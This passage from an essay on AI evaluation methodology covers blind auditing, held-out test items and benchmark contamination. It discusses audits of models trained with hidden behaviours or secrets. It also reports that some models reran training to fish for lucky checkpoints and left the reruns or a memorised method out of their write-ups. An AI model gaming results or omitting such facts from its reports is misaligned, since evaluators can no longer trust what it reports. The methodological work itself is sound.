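Two of these sources of extra evidence made the investigator worse. The copies pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. With the Petri summaries, the investigator sent the target about a third as many messages as usual, and in half of the runs it used those messages to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised without them. So a questioner that doesn't know the true answer can still pick up a false one from its evidence.

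#### What ten guesses are worth

With ten predictions, luck can considerably affect the score. A guesser who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them and be right 71% of the time, which is better than the best result in the table. The investigator doesn't have this list, so its chance level is lower, by an amount that depends on how predictable the behaviours are. Flattery, self-promotion and agreeing with users who are wrong are familiar faults of language models, so an investigator might name all three without sending a message. If a standard list of ten guesses covered five of the 14 behaviours, it would score 36%, about the same as an investigator that had talked to the target.

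A lenient judge also makes lucky successes more likely. If each of the ten predictions independently had a 4.3% chance of satisfying the judge by luck, at least one would do so in 36% of runs.

A model with nothing to find would provide the missing baseline. Because the procedure requires ten predictions, the investigator would make ten accusations against it, however normal it seemed. The judge could then compare those predictions with each of the 14 behaviours in turn. If $m_b$ is the share of runs in which at least one prediction matches behaviour *b*, the benchmark's chance level is

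$$F = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{b=1}^{14} m_b.$$

As with false confessions, the separate values of $m_b$ would be more useful than their average. If flattery matched in 90% of runs on the empty model, finding it in a real audit would be weak evidence. The original Llama would be the natural choice for this test, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that they did not remove its existing quirks, so some matches might correctly describe it. The investigator should also be able to report that it found nothing.

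Guessing cannot explain all of the successes. In one behaviour, Contextual Optimism, the target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through ordinary conversation, but it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another when it used a tool that had the target write messages as if it were the user. The investigator made the same number of predictions either way, so the evidence must have made the difference. It scored only 22.3% with its least helpful tool, which suggests that guessing alone would score below 36%, though misleading evidence may have displaced some lucky guesses.

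The evidence is less clean for a model with a bias against AI regulation. Several tools raised the number of successful runs on it from 1 of 16 to 14 or 15, but it was one of 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop the tools, with a judge that was given the true behaviours. Although the investigator was blind, the people who designed its tools knew about the bias. They had not used Contextual Optimism in development.

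### Auditors that differ only in their evidence

A more tightly controlled design varies only the evidence. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word, an instruction written in an encoded form, and the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, had to guess the secret. In the main comparison, every auditor received the same general description of the secret and one exchange with the trained model. Some also received information from that model's activations, such as words its middle layers seemed about to produce.

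These auditors did not talk to the target, so they could not lead it towards an answer. They also had fewer chances to guess correctly by luck. They could guess the word or the gender only once, and a random guess at the gender has a 50% chance of being right. They had five guesses at the encoded instruction, and their score was the highest similarity between any guess and the truth.

On ordinary questions, the extra information improved the auditors' success in most cases. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the original model, which had no secret. That information did not help, and sometimes made the auditors worse, except with the encoded instruction, where the original model could already decode some of the text. So the auditors did not do better simply because they had more to read.

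When the questions asked for the secret directly, the targets mostly refused, and their refusals contained no clues. Auditors that received the target's continuation of a partly written reply still identified the gender and the instruction more than 90% of the time. Most kinds of evidence did little to help auditors identify the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues hid the instruction from the auditor by choosing an auditor that could not decode it. A stronger auditor could have read the secret directly from the prompt. This precaution is useful when the answer has to appear somewhere in the material, but it depends on knowing what the auditor can't do.

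The way the targets were trained can also give away the answer. In an earlier version of the study, the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations. The models' activations then leaned towards the secret whatever the task, which made activation-based evidence unrealistically effective for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. Real hidden behaviours might leave fainter traces than those in either version.

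### What blinding costs

Blinding a judge only takes some software to strip labels and shuffle answers. The evaluator loses almost nothing by it, so there is little reason to skip it, even in an exploratory session. Making a test look realistic to the target model takes more work and may still fail, but leaving the hypothesis out of the prompt takes no extra work.

Blinding the questioner removes knowledge that the questioner could use. One behaviour in AuditBench was to become drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. A questioner who knew what to look for would have recognised the description. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it is much easier to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis than to think of the right one.

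The AuditBench investigator could still follow up on what it noticed. Under stricter blinding, the questioner reads from a fixed script and does not see the results, so it cannot follow up. This would be a poor way to search for unknown failures, since most of a red team's value comes from pursuing odd replies, but it works well for checking a specific suspicion, when the evaluator already knows which questions to ask.

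A human team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the same audit blind, while an AI investigator can start again in a fresh context. This advantage may not last once a benchmark is public, because later models can learn its list of behaviours in training.

A questioner who forms a suspicion while exploring is no longer blind to it, so someone else has to run the blind test, preferably with items that neither of them used in the search. Pfungst faced this problem after he discovered the head movements by openly watching von Osten. He could still act as a questioner for the stopwatch measurements, but he was no longer unsuspecting, so he compared his own timings with those of Schillings, who still thought the watches were for the horse.

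## Held-out items and a separate confirmation stage

An evaluator cannot undo the hints and verdicts given during a search, but can test the resulting hypothesis in a second stage that uses held-out items. These are questions or facts that the evaluator keeps out of every exploratory round and uses only for this final test. The questioner can then explore freely, because only the second-stage results count as evidence for the claim about the target.

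### Exploring first, then testing once

Suppose that developers have trained a version of the summarising model to soften criticism of 30 companies on a secret list. A team wants to know whether the model can tell which companies are on it. The team appoints a custodian, who holds the list and does not talk to the model during the search. The two stages could run like this:

1. The custodian shuffles the 30 names, gives ten to the questioner and seals the other 20. The custodian also seals 20 decoys, which are similar companies that are not on the list.
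2. The questioner explores with the ten names. They may suggest candidates, give verdicts, argue, retry and rewrite their prompts.
3. Once the questioner has a hypothesis, they write it down with the exact prompt, the model version and settings, and the scoring rule. The rule includes the pass mark and says how to count refusals.
4. The custodian inserts each of the 40 sealed names into the prompt and sends each version once, in its own fresh context. Nobody tells the target whether an answer was right, and the questioner sees no results until all 40 answers are in.
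5. A judge applies the written rule, and the team reports the score whether or not it supports the hypothesis.

The final prompt might be "Do you soften criticism of Norwell Foods? Answer yes or no." This question is leading, but the prompts about the decoys are leading in exactly the same way. If the questioner changes the wording after seeing the score, they are exploring again, and the next test needs new items. AuditBench similarly held out some of its models while its tools were being built.

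### Forty yes/no answers

If the target has no idea which companies are on the list and answers at random, each answer has a 50% chance of being right. The probability of 26 or more right answers out of 40 is then

$$P(X\ge 26)=\sum_{i=26}^{40}\binom{40}{i}\frac{1}{2^{40}}\approx 0.040,$$

or about 4%. For 25 or more it is 7.7%, so 26 is the lowest pass mark that keeps the chance of a lucky pass below 5%.

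The decoys keep a target from passing just by agreeing. A target that always says "yes" gets the 20 listed companies right and the 20 decoys wrong, so it scores 20. A target that says "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the company, also averages 20, and it reaches 26 less often than one that says "yes" 50% of the time.

The 4% figure would not hold if the custodian asked all 40 questions in one conversation and said "right" or "wrong" after each answer. A target that knew half the names were decoys could count how many of each kind had appeared and always guess the kind with more names left. It would average 23.5 right answers without knowing anything about the companies, and it would reach 26 about 17% of the time.

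Many targets that do better than chance will also miss the pass mark of 26. A target that is right 60% of the time passes only 32% of such tests, compared with 95% for one that is right 75% of the time. A score of 23 therefore doesn't show that the model is guessing, and an evaluator who expects accuracy only slightly above chance needs more items. A pass is about 23 times as likely from a target that is right 75% of the time as from a guesser, but the chance that a passing target was guessing isn't necessarily 4%. If a hypothesis was very implausible before the test, it may still be doubtful after a pass.

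A target could pass by noticing something the names have in common, such as most of the companies being large advertisers. Running the same 40 prompts on the model from before the training would reveal this. To test the habit itself, and not just the model's knowledge of it, the custodian could insert each of the 40 names into the same critical article, have the model summarize each version, and ask a blind judge whether each summary is milder than the article.

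### What makes an item held out

Keeping a name out of the search achieves little if it can be guessed from the other names. If all ten explored companies are airlines, the questioner may write "You protect airlines" into the final prompt. A target that has no information about the list can then answer "yes" for every sealed airline. A fresh context doesn't remove this hint, because the hint is in the prompt. Choosing decoys from the same industries makes the hint useless, because it then applies equally to the sealed names and the decoys.

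Near-duplicates cause the same trouble less obviously. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied them in training data in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that poses the same underlying problem as a test item in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They split several benchmarks in half, trained the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves.

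On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. An evaluator who looked only at the half left out of training might have concluded that the model had become better at reasoning, although its accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles did not improve. The detective puzzles are a weak comparison, because Olmo scored 28% on them and guessing would give about 24%. Training the model on texts about similar subjects that were not duplicates was a better control, and it barely changed the MuSR score.

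Even a small share of duplicates can produce the effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of test items. At that rate, synthetic duplicates of MuSR items raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in three model families. The effect varied between benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, reworded duplicates added 7 points on the unseen half and only 2 on the half they were based on.

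Software that compares wording is poor at finding such duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to pairs they had already confirmed as duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the pairs from one programming benchmark, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, the combined figure was 0.6%. A language model asked to compare the underlying tasks did much better. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs people had labelled equivalent, though it missed up to 30% of pairs in which one task was only part of the other.

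The custodian should therefore group items by the fact or problem behind them, then assign each whole group to either the search set or the sealed set. If "Do you soften criticism of Norwell Foods?" is sealed, the search should not include a question about Norwell's main brand.

The sealed items also need to be as hard as the explored ones. If they are easier, a worthless hypothesis may pass, and if they are harder, a sound one may fail. A random split makes the two sets equally hard on average, as long as the custodian makes it before anyone has seen how the target does on each item.

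When the new items are of a different kind, a lower score is hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model from a weaker model's judgements, while a server scored their attempts. The score is the share of the gap between the weak and the strong model that the training recovers. The copies reached 0.97 in five days, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers in seven.

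On new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was not statistically significant. The copies may have fitted their method to quirks of the original models and data, which Anthropic suspects is part of the explanation, but code may also be harder for any such method. Testing the method on a sealed set of the original kind of task would help separate these explanations.

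### Why a sealed set wears out

The score on a sealed test is also feedback. If the target gets 24 of 40 and the questioner rewrites the prompt and reruns it on the same names, the questioner is now using those names to search for a better prompt. A higher score may then reflect lucky wording, as in the prompt-revision loops described earlier.

A total score can reveal individual answers. If the questioner could make the target change its answer to one name at a time, each total would rise or fall by one, showing whether that company was on the list. About 40 tests would uncover the whole list from totals alone. Real revisions are much less efficient, but they use the same information. The mutual-information bound described earlier limits the resulting bias, and the limit rises as the custodian reports more scores.

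Kaggle's data-analysis competitions show the effect in practice. Contestants repeatedly submit predictive models and see each one's score on a hidden test set. At the end, the organisers score the best entries on a second, unused set. Dwork and colleagues note that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the first set. The textbook remedy they describe is to collect fresh data whenever a new attempt depends on earlier results. This takes a lot of data, since 400 sealed items divided among ten attempts leave only 40 for each.

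### A holdout designed for reuse

Controlling how much each reply reveals takes fewer resources. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to one dataset, here the exploration set, but can query the holdout only through the algorithm. Each query is for an average, such as the share of items answered correctly with a given prompt.

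The algorithm uses Laplace noise, a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative and is usually small. Its scale is its average size, ignoring the sign. The steps are:

1. Choose a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*, the number of times the algorithm may reveal a holdout result. Add noise of scale 2σ to *T*.
2. For each query, calculate the average on the exploration set and the average on the holdout.
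3. Draw new noise of scale 4σ, add it to the noisy threshold, and compare the result with the gap between the two averages.
4. If the gap is no larger, return the exploration average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average plus noise of scale σ. Reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold in step 1.
6. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

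An analyst therefore learns very little about the holdout, and can keep asking, as long as the findings hold up. Each correction for overfitting uses up part of the budget. The noise hides the influence of any single item, so the analyst can't work out individual answers from a series of carefully chosen queries. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people without revealing any individual's data.

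Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on random data, as in Smith's example of voting features, so the true accuracy could not exceed 50%. The exploration set and the holdout each contained 10,000 records with 10,000 features. A simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a minimum size in each, then combined the strongest ones to predict the label.

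With an ordinary holdout and 500 selected features, the reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets. This agreement did not confirm the result, because the analyst had used both sets to choose the features. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy, which matches the threshold of 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 of the features had a weak but real link to the label, and the analyst still found a good predictor through Thresholdout.

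The proof behind Thresholdout requires far more data than a probing session can supply. For 100 queries, a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a 5% risk of failure and a budget of one, the theorem's guarantee holds only with about 1.4 million holdout items or more. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof calls for, and Thresholdout worked with 10,000 items, which is still far more than a custodian with 40 names has.

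SparseValidate, a simpler method from the same paper, suits small sets better. It answers each query with one of two replies, such as "passed" or "failed", and limits how often it may give one of them. For the company test, the custodian could run up to ten versions of the prompt, say only whether each passed, and stop at the first pass. Until then every reply is "failed", so the questioner learns almost nothing that would help fit the next prompt to the sealed names.

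The pass mark has to rise to allow for the extra attempts. A guesser has a 0.32% chance of scoring 29 or more out of 40, so the chance of a lucky pass over ten attempts is at most 3.2%. With the original mark of 26, that upper bound would be 40%. The drawbacks are that the higher mark fails more targets with moderate knowledge, and that the questioner never learns whether a failed prompt scored 28 or 12.

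### How many items to use in each round

Some confirmation tests have to run repeatedly, for example on every new version of a model. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, analyses what an evaluator gains and loses by using more tasks each time. In the paper's setup, an evaluator draws *k* tasks in each round and publishes them with the score. A developer studies the tasks and trains the next model for whatever it expects the evaluator to test. The developer only needs to know which subjects come up, not the answers.

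More tasks make the score less noisy. If σ² is the variance of a model's scores across tasks, the variance of the average is about σ²/*k*. But after *t* rounds the developer has seen *kt* tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting harm is at most

$$\Delta_t \le 4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+|F|},$$

where $\Delta_t$ is how far the model falls short of the best possible average over all the tasks that matter to society, |*F*| is the number of those tasks, and *B* is here the largest difference that two models can show on one task.

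Suppose there are 400 such tasks and σ is 0.5, as it would be for right-or-wrong answers at 50% accuracy. With 40 tasks per round, the standard error of the score is about 8 percentage points, and the fraction in the formula reaches 50% after ten rounds. With ten tasks per round, the standard error doubles to 16 points, but the fraction reaches only 20%. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual harm may be much smaller.

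The evaluator can counteract this by adding tasks from neglected areas. If ρ is the rate of correction per round, Truong and colleagues suggest choosing *k* to minimise

$$L(k)=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k}{\rho|F|+k},$$

which gives a best value of

$$k^*=\frac{\sigma\rho|F|}{\sqrt{\rho|F|}-\sigma}.$$

For 400 tasks, a σ of 0.5 and a correction rate of 10%, the formula gives about three tasks per round. A score based on three tasks has a standard error of 29 points, which would be useless for most purposes. The formula adds a squared error to a fraction as if one unit of each were equally bad, so an evaluator who needs precise scores would have to give the squared error more weight.

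The direction of the effect is more useful than the exact value. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with tasks based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro. The evaluator initially knew about only four of the eight underlying skills. When the evaluator never corrected the mix of tasks, the harm kept growing, and it grew faster with a larger *k*. When the evaluator did correct the mix, the harm rose at first and then fell. The harm was greatest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected the mix slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

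Their model assumes that the developer sees the tasks after each round. A custodian who publishes only the score reveals much less, so the number of items can be larger. Sending the items to the target may still expose them to its developer.

### How sealed items get out

Some chat products save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. If the evaluator leaves this feature on, a verdict from Monday's exploration can reach the target during Tuesday's test, even though the new chat looks empty.

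Prompts can also become training data, depending on the terms of the service. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, studied this for ChatGPT's first year. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations in the chat interface, but not on data customers sent through its programming interface (API). Of 212 relevant papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, 90 used the chat interface. The researchers estimate that those tests gave OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

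The estimate counts the data OpenAI could have trained on, whether or not it did. When a paper didn't mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues usually assumed it had used the whole dataset. Users could also opt out of having their data used for training, although Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence that any of the papers had done so. Use of the chat interface fell quickly after the API opened in March 2023, but some researchers kept using the interface because it was free.

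Several of the papers included the correct answers in their prompts, which Balloccu and colleagues consider the worst case. Probing logs often contain them too, because replies such as "No, that isn't it" and "Yes, exactly" label the target's answers as wrong or right. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can do the same. If a developer trains the next model on such logs, asking it in a fresh context or changing the verdicts will no longer reveal the leak.

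Training on test items can raise scores considerably. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), one version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained on data that included three copies of each of six benchmarks, and it averaged 53.3% on them. A version trained on a slightly larger set of clean data averaged 42.5%. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another.

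Publishing a test item exposes it to models more slowly than evaluator feedback does, but it reaches more of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that depended on a single unseen item. The task was to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, too late to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each model received 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

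The two models also made their own measurements less reliable by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Owen and Bye were able to exclude those gains because they had the transcripts; Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns.

By the time Epoch AI finished its report in October, there were newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It did not mention the method in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up.

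The item had therefore lasted less than nine months. It was still held out for Sol and Fable 5, so their results remain valid, but it no longer measured whether Astra could invent something. An item can be held out for one model and not for another, so an evaluator has to check again for each new target. Neither of the newer models fully matched the original paper, so knowing the answer to a complex task is not always enough to complete it.

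Published items are also more likely than ordinary web pages to end up in training. Developers often filter web text for quality, and *Gaperon* (2025) found that the filters that made training most efficient also tended to rank benchmark questions highly. Keeping only the top 5% of documents under one such filter makes a benchmark question already in the collection about 20 times more likely to appear in a training batch. Developers also include test questions by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in a dataset used to train Olmo 3, whose developers had reported scores on that benchmark. The developers have since corrected the error.

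### Canary strings, private items and replacement

A canary string is a unique piece of text that test makers put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. Testers can also ask a finished model to reproduce it. The method does nothing unless developers choose to use it, and it can't catch a copy of a question posted without the string.

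*reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on LessWrong, reports that canary strings turned up in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more recently in Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google does not filter for canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. A filter that looks for the questions themselves also catches copies without the string. But *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions can still point to the answer after the exact copies are gone. The published filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried missed most reworded duplicates.

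A model can reproduce a canary string without having seen the test, because people also quote these strings in blog posts about evaluation. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, puts its string both in a public repository and on every item of an unpublished set. If a model whose developers never had access to the repository reproduces the string, the paper treats this as a sign that the unpublished set has leaked.

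That inference is weak, since anyone could have copied the string from the repository to another website. A separate string that appears only on the sealed items would be better evidence. *AgentFairBench* handles imperfect copies sensibly, though. Its software counts the single-character changes needed to turn a model's text into the string, divides by the length, and subtracts the result from one. A 28-character string with three wrong characters scores 0.89, so a slightly garbled copy is still easy to detect.

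Private items are safe from web crawlers, but the evaluator usually has to send them to the company that runs the target. A contract that forbids training on the items reduces the risk that they end up in training data, and the evaluator can avoid that risk by running a downloadable model on its own computers. Unpublished research can also supply items that no model has read, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies that use such research.

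Secrecy makes a test harder for outsiders to check, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. The custodian can reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the sealed file before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and any later change to the file would produce a different code. After the custodian retires and publishes the items, anyone can confirm that they are the ones the team sealed.

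Regularly replacing test questions limits how long a leak can do damage. LiveBench, a public benchmark, updates its questions monthly from recent sources. This stops models from memorising particular questions, but developers can still train for that kind of question if the new ones cover the same subjects in the same format. Replacement is also slow. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a well-known benchmark collection from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

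New items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the score could be mistaken for a change in the model. Running both sets on an older model with fixed weights shows how much they differ in difficulty. For some questions, the evaluator can run out of new items. An evaluator studying how a model summarises criticism can always write more articles, but the secret list has only 30 companies. Once exploration has used ten and the test has used 20, the developers would have to train another model with a new list to allow a second test.
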